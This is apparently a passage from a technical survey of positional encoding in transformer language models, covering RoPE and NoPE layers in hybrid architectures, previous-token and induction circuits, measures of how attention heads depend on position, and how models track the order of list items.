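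Cheng and colleagues found that slash heads come close to Barbero's construction, in which every token has the same query and the same key. They stacked all of a text's queries, before rotation, into a matrix and measured how much of it a single direction explains, then did the same for the keys. In each of the three models, one direction accounted for over 90% of either the queries or the keys, averaged over the slash heads. Other heads had much more varied queries and keys.

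The vectors entering these heads differ from token to token, but in the first layer of the Gemma and Llama models they all lie roughly on a cone around a common direction. The query and key matrices pick out that direction and suppress the rest. Qwen2.5 gets a similar result by adding a large constant to every query and key. With the content nearly constant, rotation causes almost all the variation in score. The fast and medium pairs contribute most to this variation because their waves reinforce one another at the target lag.

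Cheng and colleagues also found slash heads at lags above 1,000 when they used a lower threshold. The average attention at those lags was only about 0.001, a few times what an even spread would give, so these heads would be of little use for copying one particular token.

Models differ in how much they rely on a single head to attend to the previous token. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) trained RoPE models with six and eight layers on a synthetic task that depends on position. Switching off one head in an early layer made accuracy collapse, while switching off any other hardly changed it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which splits a language model's weights into simpler components, finds that one head puts most of its attention on the previous token, but many others also give that token a substantial share. One pair of query and key components contributes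 to this attention in several heads. Switching off the most obvious previous-token head in a language model may therefore understate how much the model needs previous-token attention.

### Why the result for NoPE heads does not rule out hybrids

Barbero and colleagues proved that a NoPE head cannot reliably pick out the preceding token. Their proof relies on two copies of a word having identical keys, which happens only if the head reads the token vectors directly, as in a model's first layer.

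In a hybrid, the first global layer usually comes after several local ones. In Gemma 3 4B it is layer 6, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Even one local layer with a previous-token head makes the two copies differ, because each copy then encodes the token before it, which is the start marker for the first copy and the word itself for the second. A global NoPE head can then give the first copy a higher score, so the proof no longer applies.

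A weaker form of the limit remains for repeated tokens. In a run of ten identical tokens, the second to tenth copies all carry the same record, so a single previous-token head cannot distinguish them. More local layers, or heads that attend further back, separate more of the copies. If a run is longer than the combined reach of the local layers, however, neighbouring tokens deep inside it have the same vectors, and the next global NoPE head must give them equal attention. With three local layers and a window of 4,096 tokens, as in Cohere's design, this would take a run of more than 12,000 identical tokens. Later layers may avoid this limit, because the first global layer can use the causal mask to distinguish the positions.

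In ordinary text, repeated tokens make it hard for a NoPE head to find the preceding token. At "sat" in "the cat sat", the head could attend to "cat" by its content, but every earlier "cat" would match too, and the recency signal that Dawes and colleagues describe would only favour the nearest. A hybrid can avoid this problem if its local RoPE heads find the preceding token and its global heads read their output.

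### Induction through a hybrid, step by step

Take a hybrid with sliding-window RoPE layers and global NoPE layers, such as *Muse Glimmer 30B* describes, with a local window of 2,048 tokens. Suppose that a long set of minutes opens with

Ana Ruiz chaired the meeting

and 20,000 tokens later has

the committee thanked Ana

with each word one token. The model should predict "Ruiz". The induction circuit could work as follows.

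1. In a local layer, a previous-token head at the first "Ruiz" attends to "Ana" and adds a record to the residual stream at "Ruiz": the preceding token was "Ana". The head does the same everywhere, so "chaired" gets a record of "Ruiz".
2. In a later global layer, a matching head computes a key for every token. Its key matrix reads the record, so the key at "Ruiz" in effect means "preceded by Ana". The model stores this key in the global layer's cache.
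3. At the last "Ana", the same head computes a query that fits keys meaning "preceded by Ana". The score with "Ruiz" contains no term for distance, so it would be the same 20 tokens back as it is 20,000 tokens back.
4. The head attends to "Ruiz", copies its identity to the last position and raises the probability of "Ruiz" as the next token.

By the third step, the local layers have discarded their keys and values for the opening sentence. The circuit still works because the record of the previous token was already in the residual stream when the global layer computed its key. The local layer had to attend back only one token, once, to write that record.

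The previous-token step must come first. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the token to copy and the repeated token initially share no information. A separate, earlier layer must therefore copy information about "Ana" to the position of "Ruiz". A hybrid that begins with a global NoPE layer would gain little from that layer for induction, since no earlier local head would have recorded at each position which token came before it.

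The first step also has to be precise. Suppose a perfect record gives the matching head a score of 12, and the score is proportional to the previous-token head's attention to "Ana". With the 95% calculated for a Gemma 3 local head, "Ruiz" scores 11.4. The next word, "chaired", scores only 0.3, because "Ana" is two tokens before it and got 3% of the attention there. With the 17% of a rescaled global head, "Ruiz" would score 2.0 and "chaired" 1.9, so the matching head could no longer distinguish the word that followed "Ana" from the one after it.

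In Gemma 3, whose global layers use RoPE, a matching head can instead rely on the slowest-rotating dimension pairs, and in Gemma 4 it can rely on the unrotated pairs.

The parts of this account are well supported, but the claim that they work together this way in a hybrid is an inference. Liu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They added random noise to the attention in their small hybrids and found that noise in the local layers hurt long-text performance more than the same noise in the global NoPE layers. One would expect this if the local layers do the work that needs precision and the global layers search more coarsely. But local layers do much more than find the preceding token, so the result is not evidence for induction specifically.

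### When several earlier matches compete

Matching by content finds the right surname when "Ana" has appeared only once before. If the minutes also mention Ana Lopez, 60 tokens before the end, the keys at "Ruiz" and "Lopez" both encode "preceded by Ana". If nothing else distinguishes them, the matching head attends equally to both and raises the probability of both names equally.

A preference for recent tokens can break this tie. If it adds 2 points to the score of "Lopez", the split changes from 50–50 to 88–12. In a NoPE layer, the preference has to come from the local layers' effect on the residual stream. That effect could distinguish a match 60 tokens back from one 20,000 back, but if both names were many thousands of tokens back, the tie would probably remain.

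Matching longer sequences is another solution. Suppose an early passage has "Judge Ana Ruiz" and a later one has "Doctor Ana Lopez". A text ending in "Judge Ana" should then continue with "Ruiz", even though "Lopez" is nearer. The circuit can get this right if local heads also record the token two places back, which slash heads at lag 2 could do. The position within the phrase would then be part of the content that the global head matches.

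*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) finds heads that could do this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which uses RoPE in all its layers. Head 4 of layer 13 attends from each token to the one before it. Head 8 of layer 14 carries forward information from longer chains of tokens, which could let induction heads match whole phrases. The paper also examines an induction head in layer 14 with the layer-13 head switched off, and concludes that attending to the previous token copies more than that token's identity. This is plausible, because by layer 13 a token's vector already contains information about earlier tokens.

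A hybrid could therefore resolve many ties between matching tokens without positional encoding in its global layers, as long as its local layers record enough of the surrounding phrase. It would still have difficulty when the phrases are identical and only their order in the text matters.

### The chunk boundary in Llama 4

Llama 4's fixed chunks prevent local layers from performing the first step across a chunk boundary. If "Ana" is the last token of one chunk and "Ruiz" is the first token of the next, a head at "Ruiz" can attend only to "Ruiz" itself in every local layer.

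The record at "Ruiz" may even be wrong. With only "Ruiz" visible, a previous-token head has to give it all the attention, whatever its score, and so records "Ruiz" as the preceding token. The matching head then finds no record there for a later "Ana", but a later "Ruiz" matches the false record, and the circuit raises the probability that another "Ruiz" comes next.

A boundary just before the later "Ana" does not cause this problem, because the matching head there needs only the identity of the current token, which is in the residual stream from the start. The boundary would matter for longer matches, since a record of "Judge" could not cross it either.

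This follows from the mask and the attention formula. No one seems to have measured it in Llama 4, and the model may have ways around it. A global head at "Ruiz" can't use rotation to select lag 1, but it might find "Ana" from its content and any recency signal that survives the boundary. Later layers could also learn to ignore the record at the first token of a chunk. Llama 4 Scout had some opportunity to learn this, because it was trained on texts of up to 256K tokens, the longest of which contain 31 chunk boundaries.

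The practical effect is probably small, because only one token in 8,192 is affected and texts shorter than a chunk have no boundary. A text of 10 million tokens has about 1,220 boundaries. An important name or number will rarely straddle one, and if the same pair of tokens occurs again within a chunk, that copy is recorded correctly. Sliding windows, as in Cohere's and Google DeepMind's models, avoid the gap because every token after the first can attend to the one before it.

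A simple, direct test would be to put a pair of random tokens early in a long text, repeat the first at the end, and shift the text one token at a time so that the pair moves across a boundary. If the account is right, the probability of the correct continuation should dip when the boundary falls between the two tokens.

### What local attention adds in theory

Formal results support the idea that the two kinds of layer do different jobs. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, Li and Cotterell (2026) ask which sets of strings a transformer can recognize, meaning that it correctly decides whether any string, of any length, belongs to the set. Their transformers have no positional encoding and use fixed-precision arithmetic. Each token attends only to earlier tokens, not to itself, so a window of one contains just the preceding token.

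They describe each kind of attention by the questions it can ask about the text. Global attention can ask whether something was true at some earlier position. Local attention with a window of one can ask whether it was true at the position immediately before. A model can combine its questions with "and", "or" and "not", and can nest one inside another. Li and Cotterell prove that these combinations describe exactly what such transformers can recognize:

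| Strings that … | Local only, window of one | Global only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| end with a | Yes | No | Yes |
| start with a | No | Yes | Yes |
| contain a and, anywhere later, b | No | Yes | Yes |
| contain a immediately followed by b | No | No | Yes |
| consist of balanced brackets nested at most two deep | No | No | No |

The fourth row has the same structure as an induction circuit. To recognize such a string, the model must determine whether some earlier position holds b, with a immediately before it. Neither local nor global attention can do this alone. A local head checks the condition at every position, and a global head searches for a position that meets it.

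In this theory, a head with a wider window is weaker. Without a positional encoding, a head with a window of four can detect whether the symbol *a* occurred among the last four tokens, but not exactly where. RoPE can reduce this weakness because, as Li and Cotterell note, a head that can always identify its immediate predecessor within a wider window can do whatever a head with a window of one can. Local RoPE layers in real hybrids are in this situation, with windows that span hundreds or thousands of tokens.

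Their experiments largely agree with the proofs. They trained small models on strings of up to 40 tokens and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. Without positional encoding, models with both local and global heads and a window of one were perfect at every length on the languages the theory allows for them. Models with only global heads succeeded only on the languages the theory allows for global heads alone. With a window of four, the mixed models failed on "a immediately followed by b" unless they had RoPE. Adding RoPE to the global-only models did not replace the missing local heads, and RoPE made several other results worse.

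Li and Cotterell also trained models of GPT-2's smallest size on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Making half of the heads local with a window of one lowered perplexity by 11.5 to 69.7, depending on the positional encoding. Wider windows generally helped less, and the widest sometimes did not help at all. These results are weak evidence about large hybrids because the dataset is tiny, Li and Cotterell call the experiment a sanity check, and a model with few training examples may benefit unusually from heads that focus on the preceding token.

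Jerad and colleagues tested global attention with and without RoPE on some of the same languages, again with training strings of at most 40 tokens. They recorded the maximum length up to which each model made no mistakes, averaged over training runs. On strings that end with `a`, RoPE beat NoPE at six of the seven bases they tried. On strings that start with `a`, NoPE averaged 470 tokens and RoPE between 147 and 403, depending on the base. On strings that contain `a` immediately followed by `b`, NoPE averaged 93 tokens and RoPE between 46 and 62.

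So RoPE helped with attending to the previous token but hindered searching the whole string. Jerad and colleagues conjecture that models with both RoPE and NoPE layers would keep the benefit without the drawback. They did not train such models, but the conjecture fits Cohere's finding that NoPE layers attended far more to a distant needle than RoPE layers did.

### Head-level evidence from trained hybrids

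Researchers have studied induction heads closely in models without local layers. Barez and colleagues describe how these heads appear abruptly during training, just as the model gets sharply better at learning from examples in its context. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models with MLPs, but the basic principle holds. There is much less evidence about induction heads in hybrids.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) provides the most useful evidence, scoring all 208 heads of Gemma 2 2B for induction. The strongest head, in layer 15, scores 0.94, and the paper names three more in layers 4, 17 and 22. Because Gemma 2 alternates local and global layers, these odd- and even-numbered layers show that induction heads occur in both kinds. This is not very surprising, since Gemma 2 uses RoPE in every layer and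 its local window of 4,096 tokens is wide enough for induction in most short texts. A hybrid model can therefore do the matching step in local layers too, as long as the match is within the window.

One small study by an independent researcher, *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026), covers Gemma 4. It scored the 192 heads in layers 24 to 29 of the 31B model on 95 English sentences, then attached these layers to simple non-language tasks, such as copying strings of bits, and switched off one head at a time. This clearly hurt performance on a task in 141 cases, of which 15 involved a head that specialized in the preceding token and 22 involved an induction head. Both kinds of head therefore exist in that part of Gemma 4. But five of the six layers are local, the study does not compare them with the global one, and single sentences fit easily inside a 1,024-token window.

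No comparable study of Gemma 3 or Llama 4 seems to have appeared. Yang and colleagues at Cohere averaged their measurements over all the heads in a layer, so those measurements cannot identify a circuit. To test the account directly, one could repeat a sequence of random tokens at a distance greater than the local window, then switch off the previous-token heads in the local layers. These heads would have to be switched off together, because several may share the first step. The global matching heads should then stop attending to the token that should be copied.

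## Measuring how much a head relies on position

Finding the heads in a hybrid that attend by position requires computing each head's scores with its own layer's positional encoding. Researchers have several ways to measure how much those scores depend on position, but they developed most of them on models with RoPE in every layer, and some of these measures always return zero in a NoPE layer.

### Computing a score in each kind of layer

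Let xᵢ and xⱼ be the vectors that a head reads at positions i and j, and let Δ = i − j be the lag. The score is

s(i, j) = xᵢᵀ M(Δ) xⱼ, where M(Δ) = W_Qᵀ R(Δ) W_K / √d.

The matrix R(Δ) rotates each rotary pair by an angle of Δ times the pair's frequency. In a RoPE layer, the combined query-key matrix M(Δ) therefore depends on the lag Δ, as well as on the layer's base and any rescaling. In a NoPE layer, R(Δ) is the identity, so M is the same at every lag.

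For RoPE models such as Gemma 2, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) gives an equivalent calculation that keeps the matrix fixed and rotates the input vectors instead. Both calculations must use the RoPE frequencies of the layer that contains the head.

Take pair 64 of a Gemma 3 head with 256 dimensions, and suppose that query and key point the same way in this pair and contribute 5 points to the score at lag 0. At lag 300 the contribution depends on which rotation one applies:

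| Rotation | Angle at lag 300 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Global layer (base 1 million, rescaled by 8) | 2° | 5.00 |
| Global layer without the rescaling | 17° | 4.78 |
| Local layer (base 10,000) | 172° | −4.95 |

Using the local rotation for a global head would lower this token's score by almost 10 points, which would cut its weight relative to an unaffected token by a factor of about 20,000. In a NoPE layer, the contribution is 5 at every lag. The local rotation would make it rise and fall every 628 tokens, so the head would wrongly appear to depend on position.

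Some models need further corrections. In layers with QK-Norm, the head also divides by the lengths of the query and key, so M(Δ) alone does not give the score. Llama 4's NoPE layers multiply each query by a factor that grows with its position.

The opposite mistake is to analyse a RoPE head with the fixed matrix M. By the angle-sum formula, a pair's contribution is

A cos(Δω + φ) = A cos φ cos(Δω) − A sin φ sin(Δω).

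M contains only the A cos φ part. The sine part gives different scores to the tokens one place back and one place ahead, and the previous-token head that Barbero and colleagues constructed depends on this difference. Without the sine part, that head's scores would peak at the current token.

Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, removed the sine part from one head at a time in three RoPE models and measured the loss on an induction task. In each model, the largest increase came from one of the two strongest previous-token heads. Removing that head's sine part raised the loss from 0.52 to 2.24 in Pythia-410M, from 0.56 to 1.11 in Pythia-1.4B and from 0.30 to 0.91 in Llama 3 8B.

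These models rely on the sine part, but they can learn a substitute during training. When Li trained two-layer models with a penalty that kept the sine part at zero, previous-token heads still formed, but took about 1.4 times as long as usual.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* computes the query-key matrix separately for each lag and plots how strongly particular query and key components interact. Some interactions change sharply with lag, while others stay flat and so depend only on the content of the tokens.

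### The norm of each rotary pair

The simplest measure of how a RoPE head uses its frequencies is the average length of its queries and keys in each rotary pair, computed over sample text. This gives each pair one number for queries and one for keys. Barbero and colleagues used ten Shakespeare quotations to produce the profile of Gemma 7B described earlier, in which most of the length is in the slow pairs. The value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, showed no such pattern, so the profile is probably an effect of RoPE.

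The measure relies on the fact that a pair's contribution to the score cannot exceed the product of the query's and key's lengths in that pair. But the contribution can be much smaller, and it is zero if the two are perpendicular after rotation, however long they are. A pair that adds the same amount to every token's score also has no effect on the attention weights. Finally, the lengths don't measure whether a contribution depends on position.

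Barbero and colleagues suspected that the slow pairs in Gemma 7B carry meaning, but Shi, Yin and Li (2026), in *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, found that many of these pairs depend heavily on position. The dependence was strongest around pairs 110 to 120, which have wavelengths of about 17,000 to 35,000 tokens. Even pair 120 turns about 82 degrees over 8,000 tokens, which removes 85% of an aligned pair's contribution.

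A better check is to remove dimensions and see what changes. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) plots the average lengths and the loss for models with and without RoPE as more dimensions are removed.

### Removing a pair or stopping its rotation

Shi and colleagues turn this check into two measures for each pair in each head. Both start from the head's actual scores on a text.

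1. For the RoPE Frequency Importance Score (RFIS), they subtract one pair's contribution from every score and recompute the attention weights.
2. For RoPE Positional Dependence (RPD), they keep the pair but stop its rotation, so that its content still counts and its position does not.
3. In both cases they compare the new weights with the original ones, using a distance called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A change from an even split between two tokens to 90–10 gives 0.15.
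4. They average the result over the last 128 positions of 100 long texts.

A pair with high RFIS matters for its content if its RPD is low and for position if its RPD is also high. In Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B, heads that attend strongly to the evidence for a question tend to depend on slow pairs with low RPD. Other heads depend on a band of middle frequencies and on faster pairs, where RPD is also high. Many heads show both patterns.

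The middle band moves to longer wavelengths as the training length increases. In models of 380 million parameters trained on 2,048-token texts, it spanned wavelengths of about 2,650 to 3,530 tokens with a base of 10,000, and 2,650 to 4,080 tokens with a base of one million. Doubling the training length moved it to about 6,300 tokens. This agrees fairly well with Karypis and colleagues, who found that the dominant learned wavelength was about 2.2 times the training length.

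To check that the band matters, Shi and colleagues stopped its two pairs from rotating in a trained model. Average accuracy on six tasks of retrieving facts from documents fell from 27.7% to 21.6%, while commonsense accuracy did not change. Stopping a faster neighbouring set, pairs 17 and 18, lowered the average almost as much, to 23.4%. FDA, a task with mostly long prompts, gives clearer evidence. Its accuracy dropped from 17.6% to 2.2% when the band's pairs stopped rotating, and no other pairs had an effect that large.

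They also trained a model in which the band and all slower pairs never rotated. On one needle test at 4,096 tokens, twice the training length, it scored 83%, compared with 11% for full RoPE. But a finer set of tests gave 99% at 2,560 tokens, 24% at 3,072, 83% at 4,096 and 15% at 5,120.

The slowest rotating pair had a wavelength of 1,987 tokens, so longer texts did not rotate any single pair to a new angle. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model had learned combinations of angles that still identified distances across the whole training text. If so, keeping only short wavelengths, as Gemma 4's global layers do, does not by itself guarantee stable behaviour beyond the training length.

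### Two principles for placing the functions

Shi and colleagues draw two design principles from these measurements. The first is that separate components should handle retrieval and positional work, and that each layer should mix them in proportions that vary with depth. The second is that positional components should reach only nearby tokens, and those with global reach should retrieve independently of position.

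They support the separation with a short argument. Suppose a head of dimension d should match d independent directions of content by the same rule, a full-rank matrix C, at two lags u and v. Restricted to those directions, its weights must satisfy

W_Qᵀ R(u) W_K = C = W_Qᵀ R(v) W_K.

Since C has full rank, both weight matrices are invertible, and cancelling them gives R(u) = R(v), which is impossible if the two rotations differ. A RoPE head therefore cannot use all of its dimensions to match content consistently across distances, while a NoPE head can.

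The principles were tested on 380-million-parameter models trained on 15 billion tokens in 2,048-token texts. The local components were either layers with a fading memory, similar to KDA in Kimi K3, or RoPE attention with a 128-token window. "Mixed by depth" in the table means that every layer except the first and last contains both local and global heads, with fewer global heads in early and late layers. The first and last layers have no global heads.

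| Design | Commonsense | Document retrieval | Needle, 1K–8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global RoPE everywhere | 42.3 | 25.0 | 13.8 |
| Three memory layers per global NoPE layer | 42.1 | 29.0 | 49.5 |
| Memory and global NoPE, mixed evenly in every layer | 42.9 | 27.1 | 49.4 |
| Memory and global NoPE, mixed by depth | 42.8 | 29.0 | 68.4 |
| Memory and global RoPE, mixed by depth | 42.6 | 23.7 | 22.4 |
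| 128-token window and global NoPE, mixed by depth | 42.1 | 29.3 | 89.9 |

The strongest evidence supports keeping rotation out of global retrieval. Adding RoPE to the global heads of the memory design mixed by depth, with everything else unchanged, lowered the retrieval score by over 5 points and the needle score by 46. Liu and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in hybrids with separate local and global layers.

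The case for mixing within layers is weaker, because mixing evenly did not improve results on either retrieval test. Varying the mix by depth helped on the needle test, most of all with 128-token windows, where the mixed design scored 90% at 6,000 tokens and a design with three window layers per global NoPE layer scored 11%. However, Alonso and colleagues' hybrid with separate layers retrieved almost perfectly at 12 times its training length, so separate layers can also extrapolate.

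In models with 1.4 billion parameters and queries scaled for longer texts, the mixed window design could still retrieve information at lengths up to 32K tokens, while the two memory designs tested failed from 8K tokens onward. The mixed window design scored slightly lower than the ordinary transformer on commonsense tasks (51.7 against 52.6), so the short window may reduce performance there.

### Does attention follow the token or the position?

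*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) examines how a head's scores change when the tokens before the query are reordered. The head acts positionally on a text if each position keeps its score regardless of which token is there, and symbolically if each score moves with its token.

They prove that a head can do both only if it gives all these tokens the same score. Let a(k, j) be the score that token k would get at position j. The head's original scores are a(j, j) for each j. To get from a(j, j) to a(k, k), first put token k at position j, which gives a(k, j), then move it to position k. The first change is small if the head is nearly positional, and the second if it is nearly symbolic. On average over all rearrangements,

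variance of the scores ≤ D_pos + D_sym,

where D_pos and D_sym are the mean squared departures from purely positional and purely symbolic behaviour.

For real models, they use attention weights instead. Their test text for Gemma 2 2B contains 256 sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person. They swap two sentences and compare the average attention on each of the two places before and after the swap. If the averages change from 0.30 and 0.02 to 0.02 and 0.30, the attention has followed the sentences exactly, so the symbolic score, a cosine similarity, is 1 and the positional score is 0.13. When they average the scores over swaps, they give more weight to swaps that could move more attention.

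In Gemma 2 2B, early heads were more positional and later ones more symbolic. When each rotary pair was scored as a separate head, slow pairs were symbolic and moderately fast ones were positional. Some of the fastest pairs scored high on both, which by the theorem means nearly even attention. Four Llama and Qwen models gave similar results. A head's scores can also vary with the input. When the question was about the first sentence, most heads were symbolic, and the balance shifted as the answer moved later in the text.

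To test whether frequency causes the behaviour, Urrutia and colleagues trained one-layer models with a single head and a single rotary pair, and fixed the pair's frequency at one of ten values, ranging from no rotation to one full turn over the 33-token text. The models needed a relatively fast pair to return the symbol at a given position, and a slow or unrotated pair to find the number attached to a given symbol. Models with an unsuitable frequency failed the position task most often when the answer was in the middle of the text, and the symbol task most often when the answer was near the ends.

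A harder task was to find the last occurrence of a repeated symbol. A single pair could not solve it, but an unrotated pair for matching combined with a slowly rotating pair for recency could. The recency term must keep falling with distance across the whole text, so the rotating pair must turn less than half a circle over that length. The slowest rotating pair in Gemma 4 31B's global heads reaches half a circle after only about 94 tokens, so those heads could not use this construction at long range.

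### Predicting a head's role from its weights

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures position dependence without running the model on any text. The measure, ρ, compares the query-key matrix at several lags with the matrix at lag 0:

ρ = average over Δ = 1, 2, 4, 8, … of ‖M(Δ) − M(0)‖² / ‖M(0)‖².

Here ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix, and each lag is twice the previous one, up to the context length. For a head with a single rotary pair and weights that preserve lengths within that pair, each term is 2 − 2 cos(Δω). This is almost zero if the pair barely turns within the context, and about 2 on average if it turns quickly.

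Bento compared ρ with each head's induction score on repeated random sequences. This score identifies the matching head of the circuit. The table gives the rank correlation and shows which part of the ρ ranking contains the ten strongest induction heads.

| Model | Correlation | Ten strongest induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | Lowest 14% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | Lowest 7% |
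| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | Lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | Lowest 30% |

The negative sign fits the previous section's account of induction, since the matching head relies on content rather than distance. Many heads with low ρ are not induction heads, so a low ρ narrows the search for induction heads but isn't enough to identify them. ρ also measures only how much a head could rely on position. A head with high ρ may ignore position on real text, because the vectors it reads may never have components in the directions that depend on rotation.

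The measure ρ leaves out constants added to the queries and keys. None of the four models adds any, but the omission matters for models such as Qwen2.5, where Cheng and colleagues found that heads attending at a fixed lag rely on large added constants.

Bento tested a possible use of ρ by applying YaRN only to the half of Mistral-7B's heads with the highest ρ. Perplexity on short texts rose from 7.6 to 12.9, compared with 19.4 when YaRN was applied to all heads. This is weak support for using ρ to choose heads, because changing any half of them might do less damage than changing all of them, and the test did not include a random half.

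In a hybrid, ρ should use each layer's own frequencies, and for a local layer the lags should not extend past the window. Even then, measures computed only from weights can mean different things in different layers. Li ranked heads by how much rotation the fixed matrix M contains. The strongest previous-token heads ranked in about the top fifth in three RoPE models, but around the bottom quarter in four models without RoPE.

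### What works in NoPE layers

A NoPE layer uses the same matrix at every lag, so ρ and RPD are zero for all its heads. These heads are also always symbolic by Urrutia and colleagues' definition. They could still attend more to recent tokens because of the layer's input vectors.

Pair norms and RFIS have a different problem. One can calculate them for a NoPE layer without QK-Norm, but such a layer has no natural pairs. Multiplying its queries by any invertible matrix and its keys by the matching inverse leaves every score unchanged but can change all the lengths. Removing the singular directions of M one at a time is better, because these directions do not depend on how the model stores its queries and keys.

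| Measure | In a NoPE layer |
|---|---|
| Pair norms, RFIS | Computable, but the pairs are arbitrary |
| RPD | Always zero |
| Positional and symbolic scores | Informative if the whole model reads the rearranged text |
| ρ | Always zero |
| Regression of scores on lag | Works unchanged |

The regression comes from *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026). They fit a head's scores with one free value for each lag, then add the positions of the query and key and see how much more of the variation this explains. In Llama 3.2 1B, position in the text explained at most a further 5% for any head. They studied only RoPE models, but the method uses only the scores, so it can also be applied to NoPE layers. There, the first step would measure how well lag alone predicts the score, which complements the average score at each lag that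 Dawes and colleagues plot. Running the regression on random tokens would help separate the effect of distance from that of shared topic.

Showing that a NoPE head uses position requires changing its input. The closest substitute for RPD would be to stop the rotation in the local layers and measure how the global head's attention changes. But this would also disrupt the information about preceding tokens that the global head uses to match content, so a large change would not prove that the head tracks distance.

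Moving a passage within the text is a cleaner test. In a hybrid with three 128-token sliding-window layers before its first global NoPE layer, a token's vector entering that global layer depends on at most the 381 tokens before it. If one moves a passage together with the 381 tokens before it and leaves the end of the text unchanged, the passage's keys in that layer stay the same. Its scores from the final query are then also the same whether it is 5,000 or 50,000 tokens away. Any difference in a later global layer's scores would have to come from information that earlier global layers added. In Llama 4, the passage would also have to keep its place relative to the chunk boundaries.

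No one seems to have published results from either test on a released hybrid. Shi and colleagues trained hybrids with NoPE heads but applied RFIS and RPD only to models with RoPE in every layer.

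## Keeping track of the order of items in a long context

A model that has read a list can find an entry by its content or by its place. To answer which box holds the ball, it can look for a box with "ball" attached, or work out that the ball came third and look up the third box. Looking up by place requires an item's ordinal number in the list, which neither a recency signal nor a previous-token head supplies directly. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) found that models whose positional encoding varies between layers look items up by place less often than models with the same RoPE in every layer. In a controlled comparison, removing RoPE from the global layers reduced lookup by place, while local windows alone did not.

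### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

Their method comes from *Mixing Mechanisms* by Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025). It uses pairs of prompts such as this one:

| | Original prompt | Counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First item | bottle in box C | bottle in box Q |
| Second item | pen in box A | ball in box A |
| Third item | ball in box Q | pen in box C |
| Fourth item | rock in box N | rock in box N |
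| Question | Which box is the rock in? | Which box is the pen in? |

The correct answers are N for the original and C for the counterfactual. The experimenters run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer. They then run it on the original prompt and replace its own vector at that point with the saved one, a technique called activation patching. They choose a layer at which the vector contains what the model will use to look up the answer, but not yet the answer. The later layers then do the look-up in the original list, and the result shows what the vector contained:

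- Q, if it contained the place "third", because the third box in the original list is Q. This is positional retrieval.
- A, if it contained the word "pen", because the original list has the pen in A. This is lexical retrieval.
- C, if it contained a pointer to C itself. This is reflexive retrieval.
- N, if the patch had no effect.

Reflexive retrieval is useful because of the causal mask. In "Tim loves tea", the token "Tim" comes first, so its vector can't contain anything about "tea", and the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name with "tea" attached. Instead, it copies a pointer to "Tim" onto "tea". The word "tea" in the question retrieves this pointer, and a later layer follows it back to "Tim".

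In the boxes example, patching in a pointer to C and patching in the answer C would give the same result. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated the two by using counterfactual answers that did not occur in the original prompt. Gemma 2 2B did not output the counterfactual answer when they patched the chosen layer, but it did when they patched one layer later. The vector at the chosen layer therefore contained a pointer, which could not retrieve a word absent from the prompt.

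They tested nine models, all with RoPE in every layer, on lists of up to 20 items. Positional retrieval dominated for the first and last items. In the middle of a 20-item list, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers, and many of the others were near misses, in which the model chose a neighbouring item. A simple score for each item i reproduced the model's choices well:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R].

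Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the items that the three kinds of retrieval point to. The positional term is a bell curve around i_P, with a width σ that is larger in the middle of the list. The other two terms each raise the score of a single item. The resulting choices had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version with only exact positional retrieval reached 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every item equal probability.

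Positional retrieval is thus imprecise, unlike lexical and reflexive retrieval. How imprecise it is depends mainly on the number of items. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists to the length of a 20-item list, the results changed little. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first item.

### Ordering IDs and the two-stage lookback

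To retrieve an item by its position, such as "third", a model must represent that position somewhere. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early clue by showing that models add matching tags to the vectors of things that belong together. In a text about Alice in France and Bob in Thailand, "Alice" and "France" get one tag and "Bob" and "Thailand" another. Swapping the tags of the two names, or of the two countries, made LLaMA 30B pair them wrongly, and its accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Using random vectors instead had almost no effect. Swapping the RoPE positions of the stored names also hardly changed the answers, so once the model has formed the tags, they affect its answers much more than the rotation does.

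*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) showed that such tags contain the order of the items, and introduced the term ordering ID. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the vectors of queried items are arranged along one direction by their place in the list. In one example, Box Z came first and contained coffee. Moving its vector one step along this direction made the model answer "stone", the content of the second box, and moving it two steps made it answer "map", the content of the third.

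The direction might have encoded token position rather than an item's place in the list. A control experiment added filler phrases of different lengths before the list, which changed each item's token position but not its place in the list. The value along the direction correlated strongly with the item's place and hardly at all with the length of the filler.

Newer models track order in more detail. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts that give several facts about each person or object. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, one direction encodes the order in which the people or objects appear, and another encodes the order in which the kinds of fact appear. Together they place the facts on a grid, and moving a vector across the grid changes the model's answer to match the new position.

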